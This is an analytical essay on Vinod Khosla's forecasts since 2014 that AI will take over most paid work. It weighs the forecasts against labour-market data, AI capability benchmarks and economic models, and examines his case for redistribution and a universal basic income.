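# Vinod Khosla on AI, job loss, inequality and redistribution

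## Khosla's background and his first argument about machines and jobs, 2014 to 2020

Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist, an investor who buys stakes in young companies. Since 2014 he has argued that artificial intelligence will take over most of the work people now do for pay. He wants companies to build and use it quickly, and he thinks the rules of capitalism will have to change so that most people share in the gains.

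The argument depends on a distinction between labour income, which people earn by working, and capital income, which they earn by owning companies, property or other assets. Most households live mainly on wages. If wages become a smaller share of the economy and the returns to ownership grow, those households fall behind the owners even while total output rises. Governments can offset this through redistribution, which uses taxes and payments to move income or wealth from richer people to poorer ones. One form is a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment from the government to everyone, whether or not they work.

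### Khosla's career and financial interest

Khosla trained as an electrical engineer at the Indian Institute of Technology in New Delhi, then took a master's degree in biomedical engineering at Carnegie Mellon and an MBA at Stanford. He co-founded Daisy Systems and was the founding chief executive of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Vinod Khosla*. He started his investment firm, Khosla Ventures, in 2004. By October 2020 he had a fortune of $2.6 billion, most of it from technology investments (AIwire, 2020).

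His best-known investment dates from 2019, when Khosla Ventures paid $50 million for 5 per cent of OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. OpenAI was then a non-profit with no clear way of making money. The investment was twice as large as any first investment Khosla had made in 40 years, and he wrote to the firm's backers to apologise for it, according to Lazarus (2026) in *OpenAI's original VC bet*. Lazarus says only that the stake is probably worth billions now. At a valuation of $300 billion, which OpenAI has since passed, a full 5 per cent would be worth $15 billion, though early investors' percentages normally shrink as a company issues new shares. In July 2026 the firm was in talks to raise up to $5.5 billion for new funds, its largest sum ever, according to Dina (2026) in *Khosla Ventures is raising up to $5.5bn, its biggest ever*.

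Khosla therefore gains if companies adopt AI fast, and he stands to lose if governments tax capital heavily. His financial interest explains his enthusiasm about deployment much better than it explains his talk of redistribution. He also published the argument about jobs five years before he invested in OpenAI, although he was already funding start-ups that aimed to replace human judgment.

### The 2014 essay

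Khosla made the case in a 2014 essay for Forbes, parts of which he reused ten years later. The essay is about machine learning, software that derives its own rules from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Khosla thinks such software may come to make better decisions than trained people do, without needing to copy the brain. Many specialised programs, each better than most people in its own field, would have the same effect on employment as a single program that could do everything a person can.

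Some of his examples come from his own portfolio. Khosla Ventures was backing entrepreneurs who wanted to use machine learning in place of farm workers, warehouse workers, hamburger flippers, legal researchers, financial intermediaries, psychiatrists and some of what cardiologists do. He also cites the hedge fund Renaissance, which relied on machine intelligence instead of hiring traditional Wall Street analysts, and a system that scheduled night workers for the Hong Kong subway. The evidence is uneven, because Khosla described the portfolio companies as "trying", while the hedge fund and the subway were already using their systems.

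Khosla then argues from history that earlier tools, such as the tractor and the spreadsheet, let workers do more in an hour and so earn more. People kept up through education, because each new tool needed someone who knew how to use it. He claims that tools stop helping workers in this way once software is better than they are at both the thinking and the knowledge a job requires, because they then have no ability for it to amplify. Employers need fewer people, and those they keep have less power to ask for good pay.

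Retraining fails for the same reason. A displaced clerk who spends two years learning a new trade has gained little if software learns it sooner and does it better. Khosla expects the top 10 to 20 per cent of any profession to go on doing well, but he doubts that the other 80 per cent could compete. When engines outdid people at physical labour, people moved into mental work. If machines outdo them at that as well, he is not sure what they will have left to offer. They might still offer creativity, but he thinks machines may surpass them there too. He also compares this change with the move out of farming in the early twentieth century. The comparison is awkward for him because the people who left the farms found other jobs, and his argument requires that most displaced workers would not.

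As a result, labour loses value relative to capital, and even more relative to "ideas", by which Khosla means the knowledge and energy of entrepreneurs. He treats ideas as a third source of wealth that economists neglect. But entrepreneurs mostly collect the value of their ideas as capital income, through shares in companies.

None of this makes the economy poorer. Khosla expects abundance and inequality to grow together, and offers a sum to show how large the abundance might be. At 2 per cent growth a year for a century, an income of $40,000 becomes

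$$40{,}000 \times 1.02^{100} \approx 290{,}000$$

in today's purchasing power, and he expects falling prices to stretch it further. The arithmetic is right. But 2 per cent is growth per head, an average, and Khosla's own argument is that the average and the typical worker will part company. The person on $40,000 gets to $290,000 only if that person's pay keeps pace with the average, which is exactly what he doubts.

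The essay also contains a plain error about how economists measure inequality. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it (Our World in Data, 2023). Khosla writes that productivity may raise average incomes while reducing both the Gini coefficient and median incomes (the median is the income of the person in the middle). He means that it may raise the Gini coefficient, since his next sentence is about widening disparity. For example, if five people earn $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000, their average and median incomes are both $40,000, and their Gini coefficient is 0.20. If their incomes change to $15,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $145,000, the average rises to $50,000, the median falls to $30,000, and the Gini coefficient rises to about 0.45, which is the pattern Khosla describes.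 Changing "reducing" to "raising" for the Gini coefficient corrects the error and leaves his reasoning intact.

### The "lump of labour" reply

Khosla was answering two other investors, Steven Rattner and Marc Andreessen, who had both written in 2014 that robots were no threat to employment. In a series of posts, Andreessen (2014) called the fear of robots a case of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine does is lost to people. He cited the economist Milton Friedman's view that human wants are infinite, and argued that when machines make one thing cheap, people spend the savings on something else, which somebody has to produce. Andreessen repeated the argument in a June 2014 column for the Financial Times, which EconoSpeak's *Supply Creates Its Own Demon* (2014) quotes and disputes. His firm published an essay along the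 same lines in 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

Rattner argued that wages and living standards cannot rise unless workers produce more per hour, so a country should welcome machines and train people for more skilled jobs. He granted that some workers could not retrain and would need better welfare programmes. Khosla complained that Rattner treated this group as a minor problem.

On infinite wants, Khosla gives way at once: he suspects that Andreessen and Rattner are right. His disagreement lies elsewhere, and a little notation makes it easier to see. Let $W$ be all the work that people want done and $s$ the share of it that software does. People are then left with

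$$W(1 - s).$$

Friedman argues that $W$ has no ceiling, while Khosla argues that $s$ may keep rising, in new kinds of work as well as old ones. If software goes from doing none of the work to doing half, total demand must double to keep people as busy as before. If it does nine-tenths, demand must grow tenfold. Pay is also a problem, because an employer has little reason to pay a person much more than the price of software that does the same task equally well.

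So Khosla does not commit the "lump of labour" fallacy. Andreessen wrote that anyone who thinks "this time is different" must believe either that new wants will stop appearing or that new wants will not help most people. Khosla believes the latter, but in 2014 he lacked evidence for it. Andreessen could cite 200 years in which new work had appeared. Khosla replied that economists extrapolate from the past without asking whether its causes still hold. That is a fair warning, but it does not show that the causes have changed. Khosla also does not consider a good reply to his argument, which is that as long as a job keeps some steps that only a person can do, making the other steps cheaper can raise the value of the human steps, and with it the worker's pay. The dispute depends on whether enough such steps remain for ordinary workers.

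The three men were closer on policy than their quarrel suggests. Andreessen also wanted a "vigorous social safety net", and expected economic growth to make it easy to pay for. Mother Jones' *What Marc Andreessen Gets Wrong About Our Future Robot Overlords* compared that hope to a late-night infomercial. Andreessen asked readers to imagine a world where machines provide housing, food and health care free to everyone. Khosla, a self-described technology optimist, thinks such a world is possible but doubts that everyone would be included under the present rules.

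In CEPR's *Robots and Productivity Growth* (2014), the economist Dean Baker agreed with Rattner that robots are just another form of productivity growth, but criticised him for attributing people's gains and losses to technology and globalisation. Baker blamed government policies designed to favour some groups over others. Khosla holds a similar view of the tax code, and that view shapes the remedies he prefers.

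### The 47 per cent

Khosla writes in his essay that 47 per cent of 702 "job functions" were at risk of automation. The figure comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), but Khosla misreports it slightly, because it is a share of American workers, not of occupations. The 702 occupations employed about 138 million people, so the estimate covers roughly 65 million jobs.

Frey and Osborne, both at Oxford, worked with machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not, choosing the ones they felt surest about. They described every occupation with nine scores from a US government database, including manual dexterity, originality and negotiation. Then they trained a statistical model on the 70 labels and used it to give all 702 occupations a probability of automation, counting anything above 0.7 as high risk. The model was good at reproducing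 labels it had not seen, scoring about 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. That score is evidence that the researchers' opinions were consistent, but not that they were right.

Frey and Osborne estimated what technology could do in a job, not how many people would lose work or pay. They wrote that the jobs were potentially automatable over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two". Five years later, after many readers had taken the figure as a forecast, Osborne and Frey (2018) insisted in *Automation and the future of work* that it "wasn't even a prediction". They were also defending it against much lower estimates. Researchers at the University of Mannheim had arrived at 9 per cent and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, at 14 per cent. Both used data on individual workers, because people with the same job title do different things. Osborne and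 Frey replied that one truck driver's work is much like another's, and that in the Mannheim model a job looked safer from automation if the person doing it had a doctorate.

Employment has since moved somewhat in the direction the risk scores suggested. Across 21 countries over roughly the following decade, the OECD (2021) found that jobs at high risk of automation grew by 6 per cent and jobs at low risk by 18 per cent. Total employment rose in every country. A 2026 presentation by the Chicago Fed, part of the US central bank, covers 73 American occupations from 2019 to 2024. Average employment fell by 2.6 per cent in the high-risk group and 6.3 per cent in the moderate-risk group, and rose by 1.9 per cent in the low-risk group. Wages rose by 21 to 26 per cent in the three groups, with the largest rise in the high-risk group, contrary to what Khosla's argument would suggest. The number of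 telemarketers halved while the number of fashion and other models more than doubled, though both occupations had scored 98 per cent or higher for risk.

Khosla said in 2014 that the 47 per cent was too low, because the researchers underestimated how the technology might develop. He has turned out to be right about its capabilities. Frey and Osborne thought computers were unlikely to take over work requiring creative or social intelligence within a decade or two. The Chicago Fed's presentation cites newer research that ranks writing, editing and programming among the occupations most exposed to AI, many of which Frey and Osborne had rated relatively safe. Yet the most exposed occupations, taken together, added jobs between 2019 and 2024.

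### How much Khosla was willing to claim

Khosla was more cautious in 2014 than in his later statements. Looking 50 years ahead, he says that machines will not replace every human function but that many, "maybe even a majority", may not be needed, and that "we may need" a version of capitalism that cares about more than efficient production. Near the end he calls all of this speculation and warns against early national action that could be drastic or irreversible. He expects that structural changes will "probably" be necessary in the long run. Until then he asks for debate and for narrower help to the people whom inequality hurts.

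He is just as guarded about redistribution, which he suspects will be needed but says should be the last resort. He would first change the rules that make labour expensive and capital cheap. A government subsidises machines when it lets companies write off their cost quickly, and the United States raises the cost of each hire by expecting employers to pay for health insurance. Khosla argues that a seemingly neutral market already contains many such policy choices, so a government could make different ones that favour workers.

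This observation is sensible, but it fits badly with the rest of the essay. Rules that make people cheaper relative to machines slow the replacement of people, and Khosla wants machine learning deployed rapidly. Such rules also help only while people and machines compete on price. If software becomes far better and far cheaper than most workers, as he expects, no ordinary change in depreciation rules or health insurance will close the gap, and society will have to rely mainly on the last resort.

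### "Bribing the population"

By 2016 the idea of paying people whether or not they work was gaining support among technology investors. The start-up incubator Y Combinator was committing reportedly tens of millions of dollars to a basic income project, according to MIT Technology Review's *Basic Income* (2016). That August, Anand Giridharadas interviewed Khosla for The New York Times, and Khosla spoke of a guaranteed minimum income, which he had not mentioned in the Forbes essay. He said that capitalism exists "by permission of democracy", and he described redistribution as "bribing the population".

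Khosla's remarks can be read generously as describing a social contract: voters let investors grow rich but may withdraw their consent if the arrangement stops working for them, so investors owe them a share. A harsher reading is that he is describing protection money, paid to keep the public quiet while the winners keep what they own. Douglas Rushkoff, a writer on technology, took the harsher view of Silicon Valley as a whole. He argued in *Tech Firm's Push For Universal Basic Income Is Self-Serving* (2017) that the industry was acting in its own interest, and in *How Silicon Valley Came to Support Universal Basic Income* (2018) he called basic income "no gift to the masses".

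Khosla's other writing gives some support to each reading. In 2014 he warned that inequality beyond a certain point leads to social unrest, which gives an investor a reason to pay for redistribution. He also made an argument from fairness, writing that he had grown up believing in some inequality together with plenty of social mobility, and that the well-off should be willing to tilt the field towards people with less luck. The word "bribing" is hard to square with anything but the harsher reading. But "permission" is more than a euphemism, because it means voters have the final say, and they could ask for much more than a bribe.

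A payment meant to prevent unrest need only be large enough to do so, and it leaves ownership unchanged, whereas a fair share of the gains would grow as the gains grew and might include ownership. In these years Khosla named no amount, tax or date, so his words fit either policy. His motive matters less than it may seem to, because a guaranteed income of a given size does the same for the person who receives it whether its backers act from generosity or fear.

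### Other dangers come first

Khosla repeated the line about permission in *AI: Scary for the Right Reasons* (2017), and added that democracy should have the tools to correct for disparity. He wrote that robot taxes and basic income "may become valuable tools". He was now bolder about the scale of the change and said AI might displace the vast majority of current jobs, whatever their skill level, and that radiologists might be in more danger than truck drivers. He thought emotional labour might be the last kind of work machines could not match.

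Still, he considered the use of AI by governments and criminals a greater danger than job loss. He pictured automated accounts drowning out public opinion and synthetic voices flooding Congress's phone lines. He worried that China and Russia would gain an advantage because they cared less about privacy and could read the research that Western laboratories published. AI might also concentrate the world's wealth in a few countries, and no national basic income would reduce that kind of inequality. He thought all this could happen within ten years, whereas inequality caused by AI would take a decade or more to matter and a rethinking of capitalism might be many decades off.

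His suggestions included limits on investors from outside NATO in American AI companies and public funding for AI research on national security grounds. Either measure could have benefited an American investor in AI. But concern about China does seem to have guided his own decisions. He told Lazarus that he backed OpenAI in 2019 partly because he did not want Chinese AI to dominate the West.

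## The 2024 essay on abundance, lost jobs and a changed capitalism

In March 2023 Khosla spoke of freeing humanity from the need to work, as Albergotti (2023) reported in *Vinod Khosla on how AI will 'free humanity'*. That October he told The Wall Street Journal's Tech Live conference that within ten years AI would "do 80% of 80% of all jobs that we know of today". RealClearMarkets' *Khosla, Sam Altman, and the Beautiful Future Ahead* (2023) welcomed this as "incredibly optimistic news".

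Khosla makes his argument most fully in the essay *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, published on 20 September 2024, according to Semafor's *Vinod Khosla on OpenAI, national security and AI's climate impact*. He argues that AI will generate more than enough wealth for everyone, but that whether everyone gets a share will depend on policy. He later wrote a shorter summary and revised the essay, and some of the revisions fix weaknesses in the original.

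### 80 per cent of 80 per cent

Khosla estimates that AI can do 80 per cent of the work in 80 per cent of all jobs. If every job counts equally, the share of all work is

$$0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$$

That leaves people with 36 per cent of the work, made up of all the work in a fifth of jobs (20 per cent of the total) and a fifth of the work in the others (16 per cent). Khosla names doctors, salespeople, farm workers, structural engineers and chip designers among the jobs he has in mind. He describes no method, so his figure is one investor's judgment, whereas Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent came from a model that other researchers could criticise.

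It is also an estimate of what AI could do, and Khosla sometimes obscures this by switching from "work" to "jobs". Suppose a firm employs five accountants and AI takes over four-fifths of each one's work. The firm could dismiss four of them, or keep all five and serve five times as many clients. Across the whole economy, demand would have to rise to about 2.8 times its current level to keep people as busy as before (1 divided by 0.36, the share of work left to people).

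Khosla's timeline has also changed. In 2023 he gave ten years. He gave no date in the original essay, then wrote "over the next 25 years, possibly" in the revision. By May 2025 he was saying about 2030.

Khosla hedges the estimate by noting that a country may forbid AI to do a job it is able to do, and he expects countries to make different choices. In the revised essay he adds that people may prefer work made by humans, and that adoption may be "substantially slower" than the technology allows. For the next decade he expects professionals to supervise four or five AI "interns" each, and he thinks robots are perhaps five to ten years behind software. He warns of a transition of 10 to 25 years that "could be very messy". He compares it with the decline of farming, which employed over 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and 4 per cent in 1970. That change took three generations, and he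 thinks this one will go much faster.

### Cheap expertise and small incomes

Khosla expects software to make expertise nearly free and robots to make manual labour very cheap. He gives the example of American doctors, a million people who earn $300,000 each, or $300 billion a year in total. If the price of their expertise falls by 90 per cent, total spending holds steady only if patients use ten times as much of it. Khosla thought this likely in the original essay, but in the revision he calls it "hard to know". In the summary he says it is "unlikely", because people will not break more bones when orthopaedic care gets cheaper, though they might use more preventive and mental health care. Accounting has less room to grow, since a company does not need ten times as many audits.

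The change of mind affects the rest of the argument, because Khosla's claim that a small income will buy a lot depends on bills shrinking across most of the economy. If patients use ten times as much care, they are healthier but their bills stay the same, and the $300 billion goes to whoever owns the software. Their bills shrink only if use grows by less than the price falls.

He put figures on that claim in March 2026, in an interview for Fortune's *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be* (2026), saying that labour accounts for $15 trillion of American GDP and that this sum "will mostly go away". The $15 trillion figure is right, since employers paid $15.05 trillion in 2024 and $15.77 trillion in 2025, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Income*, a series from the St. Louis Fed's database. The essay's estimate of 64 per cent would be about $10 trillion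 of the 2025 total, so his prediction goes well beyond it only if "mostly" means nearly all. Even the $10 trillion figure assumes that employers everywhere use AI for everything it can do, and that the work it takes over pays as well as the work it leaves to people.

A dollar that an employer stops paying in wages can lower prices, raise profits or pay for chips, electricity and robots. Khosla predicts both a collapse in prices and a large shift of income from labour to capital, but both would come out of the same saved wages. Which effect is larger depends on how hard sellers compete. In the essay he expects strong competition, because individuals and small teams can now build AI products with few resources. Fortune reports, however, that in the 2026 interview he guessed that AI companies would compete over who has the most computing power, which small teams cannot afford.

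Khosla also predicted that by 2040, $30,000 and "maybe $10,000" will buy much more than an income of $100,000 does today. Prices would have to fall by at least 70 per cent for the $30,000 claim to hold and at least 90 per cent for the $10,000 one. Over 14 years, those falls work out to about 8 and 15 per cent a year respectively.

### Land and other things that stay scarce

Such averages depend heavily on whatever does not get cheaper. Let $h$ be the share of a household's budget that goes on things whose prices stay put, and $d$ the fall in all other prices. What $100,000 buys today would then cost

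$$100{,}000 \times [h + (1-h)(1-d)]$$

If a fifth of the budget is fixed and everything else becomes 95 per cent cheaper, the total is $24,000, which is consistent with Khosla's $30,000. His $10,000 would be impossible, because the fixed fifth alone costs $20,000.

Land is the resource most likely to stay in fixed supply, because robots may build houses cheaply but cannot make more plots near the centre of a city. In the 2026 interview, Khosla called housing "the hardest problem", then moments later listed it among the things that would be almost free. In the revised essay he says that steel, cement and copper "may be the only real constraints", and he expects AI to find more of them. He came closer to the problem of scarce land in 2014, when Khosla Ventures published his remark that technology workers were crowding other people out of San Francisco's housing, but the 2024 essay does not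 include that remark.

Cheap goods could even push land prices up. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with one good that automation makes ever cheaper and another, such as land, in fixed supply. In the simplest case the total rent on land is

$$R = k(M - E)$$

where $M$ is the economy's resources, $E$ is what people spend on the automated good, and $k$ measures how much they want land compared with everything else. With $k = 1$ and $M = 100$, a fall in $E$ from 60 to 20 raises rent from 40 to 80. A lower price for the automated good is not enough to cause this, because people may buy so much more of it that they spend as much as before. This is theory without data, but it makes trouble for Khosla's best case. If people do not break more bones, they have money left over, and some of it goes into bidding for the same land. Those who own land gain from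 that, and tenants living on a fixed payment lose.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds similar limits in production. As long as some human work remains essential, the scarcity of that work holds back growth. Economists call a version of this Baumol's cost disease, in which services that need people take a growing share of spending as other things get cheaper. If AI can replace people entirely, the limit becomes physical capital such as computing hardware and robots. Khosla himself makes an exception for one human service, leaving procedures like heart surgery out of the health care he expects to be nearly free. The more such exceptions there are, the less of the $15 trillion goes away.

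### Customers without wages

Low prices don't help people who have no income. In February 2026 Citrini Research, which publishes a finance newsletter, imagined a 2028 in which AI lay-offs had destroyed consumer spending, American unemployment had reached 10.2 per cent and share prices had fallen 38 per cent from their peak. Lichtenberg (2026), in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%*, discusses this scenario alongside Khosla's. The trading firm Citadel Securities replied that demand for software engineers had risen 11 per cent in a year and that productivity gains have historically raised real incomes. One year of hiring in one occupation is weak evidence about 2028, and Khosla has rejected the argument from history since 2014.

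Companies might bring about such a slump even if they saw it coming. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry whose workers are also its customers. Suppose a worker costs $100 and AI can do the same work for $30, so the firm saves $70 by replacing the worker. The dismissed worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost pay from a new job or benefits and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If ten equal firms share the market, the firm that cut the job bears only $3.50 of that loss. Each firm therefore automates more than the firms would choose together, and twice as much when there are very many firms. A UBI raises living standards in this model but does not change what a firm gains by cutting one more job, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on automation instead.

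Their basic model, though, adds up workers' pay in dollars and leaves out how much more those dollars would buy if goods became cheaper. Khosla's case rests on what money buys, so the model does not refute him, but it does show that he cannot count on companies to protect their own customers.

Khosla has come to accept that the low-price economy he envisions depends on people being given an income. He originally expected people to consume more as prices fell, but in the revised essay he expects this "if mechanisms like universal basic income (UBI) are adopted", and in the summary he calls his vision "only possible with a UBI-like mechanism". When Elon Musk predicted in 2026 that money would not matter by 2036, Khosla agreed "only if the politics permits this great abundance" and linked to the essay (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*).

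### A million dollars a head

To show that a country could afford a UBI, Khosla projects American GDP per head 50 years ahead. Growth of 5 per cent a year multiplies income by

$$1.05^{50} \approx 11.5$$

His result of about $1 million therefore implies a starting point near $87,000, roughly the US figure at the time. Small changes in the growth rate change the outcome a lot. The last column shows the cost of a UBI of $30,000 per person. That amount is only an illustration, since the essay doesn't give one.

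| Annual growth per head | Income multiplied by | GDP per head after 50 years | $30,000 UBI as share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | $87,000 | 34% |
| 2% | 2.7 | $235,000 | 13% |
| 4% | 7.1 | $620,000 | 5% |
| 5% | 11.5 | $1,000,000 | 3% |

Khosla assumes that total GDP grows by 5 per cent a year but applies that rate to GDP per head. If the population grew by half a per cent a year, GDP per head would reach about $780,000. The error matters little, because even ordinary growth of 2 per cent would make a fixed payment far easier to afford.

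But a payment that costs only 3 per cent of GDP is also only 3 per cent of the average income. Its recipients might live well by today's standards and still be much further behind their neighbours than a person on $30,000 is now. To keep their relative position, they would need a payment that grew with the economy, which would always take the same third of GDP. The calculation supports UBI as a floor under living standards, but not Khosla's suggestion in the revised essay that UBI "may be the best equalizer".

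The million dollars also seems to clash with Khosla's statement that GDP "could conceivably decrease" while people consume more. Both can be true if the million is real output, measured at constant prices, and the decrease is in money terms. Suppose an economy bakes 100 loaves and sells them for $1 each, so its people earn $100 in total. If AI raises output to 300 loaves and the price falls to 20 cents, they earn $60, or 40 per cent less, but eat three times as much. Khosla blames GDP for missing this increase, but statisticians already publish real GDP, which corrects for price changes and would show it. He also says deflation would make the million buy even more, but that counts the same price falls twice if the 5 per cent is real growth.

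Falling money incomes make existing debts harder to repay, even if bread becomes cheaper. A family that borrowed $300,000 on an income of $100,000 owes three years' pay. If its income drops to $30,000, it owes ten years' pay. Khosla does not discuss household debt. A central bank could try to prevent falling incomes by creating enough money to keep prices from falling. The gains would then arrive as higher money incomes, but Khosla doubts that monetary policy will have as much power as it used to.

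### What Khosla kept from 2014 and what he changed

Khosla reused whole passages of his 2014 essay in the 2024 one, including, word for word, the sentence that gets the Gini coefficient backwards. He removed that sentence in the revision, where he says instead that median income should rise along with the average. The 2024 essay credits "someone" with a saying he attributed to Karl Marx in 2014. It also presents Andreessen's picture of a "consumer utopia", which Khosla quoted in 2014, as his own in nearly the same words.

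Khosla's policy views have changed more than his prose. In 2014 he called redistribution the "last resort", but he has dropped that phrase and now says UBI "could become crucial". *Silicon Valley billionaire Vinod Khosla says AI will handle 80% of work* (Royle, 2024) presents UBI as his only solution, which makes him sound surer than he was. Khosla lists income redistribution, minimum living standards ("perhaps UBI?"), unspecified legislation and "transition funds" like Norway's oil fund.

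In 2014 Khosla wanted capitalism to pursue more than efficient production, and he now describes lower income disparity as "an equally important outcome". He calls this "empathetic capitalism". The reasoning is that a poor society needs all its output, while a very rich one can give some up for the sake of equality. That is plausible, but Khosla sets no target for disparity and no rule for cases where the two goals conflict. In the one conflict he discusses at length, how fast to deploy AI, he favors efficiency.

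His view of work has changed too. The 2014 essay is about people who lose their jobs, but in 2024 he is just as troubled by the jobs themselves. He calls mounting wheels on an assembly line for 30 years, or farm work in 100°F heat, "a form of servitude", and he is nearly as critical of investment bankers' 16-hour days on spreadsheets. He imagines a one-day working week, which the revision changes to three days. Plenty of people in those jobs might agree with him, but they work for the wage, and a farm worker who loses both job and wage has not gained any freedom. AI frees people in Khosla's sense only if a payment replaces their wages soon enough.

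### Why he would not slow down

Khosla's strongest argument for moving quickly is that AI could help people who now have no access to experts. He wants a nearly free AI doctor for everyone and a tutor for every child, and says the four billion people in the poorer half of the world have the most to gain. He cites a finding in The Lancet that better primary care could prevent 63 per cent of child deaths in the worst-affected countries, or about 6 million a year. By his own account that research is twenty years old, and child mortality has fallen a great deal since. An AI doctor also cannot supply vaccines or clean water. Still, delay would lead to some deaths, which critics leave out if they count only lost jobs.

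He adds that ageing countries will need AI to make up for a shortage of young workers, and that the societies that adopt it most fully will have the most to share. He also thinks that falling behind China is more dangerous than AI, and that no treaty could prevent it because nobody could verify how a country uses AI. He supports more safety research and, after testing, compulsory "off switches", but wants "no regulation before its time".

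Khosla's comparison with farming weakens his argument here. He says AI will be harder to adjust to because it will come faster, which implies that a slower change would hurt less. The people harmed by speed are also not the same people who benefit from it. An accountant in Ohio may lose a career years before a family in rural India gets a good doctor, and growth in total output does not by itself compensate the accountant.

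Khosla's timetable for policy makes this worse. He repeats his 2014 warning against drastic national action and asks for "continued small policy changes this next decade". Under his 2023 forecast, AI would be able to do most of today's work before that decade ended.

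## The forecast of job loss by 2030 and the evidence for it

Khosla used to speak of ten years, but in August 2025 he told the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath that AI would be able to do most of the work in 80 per cent of jobs "within the next three to five years" (between 2028 and 2030), according to the transcript in The Singju Post's *College Degrees Are Becoming Useless* (2025). *Khosla warns of disrupted decade before AI boom brings abundance* reports that he said "well before 2030" at a conference for large investors at Stanford that year. On Fortune's podcast in March 2026 he went back to "about 2030".

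Khosla's date for the end of compulsory work has moved much further. In August 2024 he told Rajvanshi (2024), in *Why Vinod Khosla Is All In on AI*, that he thought the need to work would disappear in 30 to 50 years. By July 2025 he was saying 2040, according to Lutz (2025), in *Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla predicts AI will replace 80% of jobs*. He had brought the date forward by at least 14 years in less than a year. AI improved rapidly in those months, but a forecast that changes this much so quickly needs a wide margin of error.

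In June 2026 he forecast job loss itself, telling the podcaster Sam Harris that if companies did whatever was most efficient, "we'd probably get to 50% unemployment or underemployment by 2035 or so", according to the transcript of Making Sense's *When Robots Take Over* (2026). He added that this could not happen without a lot of political resistance. The forecast is therefore conditional, and "probably" is weaker than the "almost certainly with no doubt" he had offered Kamath about AI's abilities.

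The forecast is also hard to test. American unemployment peaked at about 25 per cent in the Great Depression, so 50 per cent would be an unprecedented catastrophe, but "underemployment" could mean something much milder. Government statisticians count anyone who did an hour of paid work in a week as employed, so an accountant whose only work is now selling bread on Saturdays would not count as unemployed.

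### Capability in the quotations, displacement in the headlines

Journalists have often made Khosla's forecasts sound more drastic than they are. Fortune reported in a July 2025 headline that AI would replace 80 per cent of jobs by 2030, but the article quotes Khosla as saying only that AI "will be able to do" the work. Fortune drafted the article with generative AI and had an editor check it. Business Today's *AI could replace 80% of jobs in 5 years* (2025) overstates the Kamath interview in the same way. Munis (2026) is headlined *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla thinks 80% of jobs could vanish*, but the article calls the jobs "AI-capable".

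Khosla does not always distinguish between the jobs AI could do and the jobs that will be lost. He began to tell Kamath that most jobs "will be done" by AI, then corrected himself to "will be capable of being done". But on Fortune's podcast he moved within a few sentences from jobs that AI could do to $15 trillion of labour that would mostly go away. Later that month, at a forum in Washington, he predicted "massive job dislocation".

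### From AI interns to lay-offs

Khosla expects AI to begin as the "interns" of his 2024 essay, which professionals train and supervise. He told Rajvanshi that year that this stage would last ten years, and compared it with the development of self-driving cars. By 2026 he was calling it only "an interim period". He told the investors at Stanford that the next five years would look "very decent" for companies, with higher productivity and lower costs, and that large lay-offs would follow between 2030 and 2040.

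Lichtenberg reports that Khosla expects that decade to be "really chaotic, and country by country, different". Khosla thinks German companies, which have workers' representatives on their boards, are very unlikely to let AI replace jobs, but that Chinese companies will. He expects things to settle down after 2040, provided governments redistribute wealth.

Some jobs may be lost even at the intern stage. Khosla told Rajvanshi that with five AI interns "one teacher can do the job of five teachers", and a school that wants no more teaching than before could then dismiss the other four. In his more hopeful example, American patients see a primary care doctor about once a year and Australians four or five times, so AI could bring American care up to the Australian level without more doctors.

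People at the start of their careers are most at risk at this stage, because an AI intern does the work that junior staff learn from. A firm that stops hiring juniors saves money immediately but later has too few experienced supervisors. That shortage won't harm the firm if AI can do the senior work by then, but it will if Khosla's dates are too early.

As an investor, Khosla is drawn to businesses that use AI to replace existing services and workers. He advised Kamath's audience to look for a service provided without AI and make it obsolete on cost, performance or quality. At Stanford he described a company with $100 million in annual revenue that had replaced its whole accounting team with one person and AI software, and said start-ups were pitching his firm on doing the same in human resources and customer support. He told Harris that for AI to be fully effective "we should have large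 scale job displacement".

He also told Harris how far companies would have to go. Within a decade, he said, every American corporation will be failing unless it has quadrupled its revenue per employee, or cut its staff to a quarter for the same revenue. Since

$$4^{1/10} \approx 1.15$$

that means growth of about 15 per cent a year for ten years. Khosla's own forecast of falling prices makes the target harder still. If a company's prices halved, each employee would have to produce eight times as much to bring in four times the revenue.

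### What AI can do now

The capability half of the forecast looks much stronger than it did when Khosla made it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives them tasks, mostly in software, and compares them with skilled people. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour. METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that pace holds, the horizon in hours after $m$ months will be

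$$27 \times 2^{m/3.6}$$

which passes 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, in the autumn of 2028. Khosla's date of 2030 is not reckless by this measure.

But few employers would keep a worker who failed at half their assignments. The 27-hour figure also comes from tasks with checkable answers, which makes failures easy to catch. A manager who settles a dispute between two departments may not find out for a year whether the decision was right.

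*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work. It measures how well AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, complete real projects of the kind that clients pay freelancers for. An agent's score is the share of projects in which its work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent and two other leading models scored about 21 per cent.

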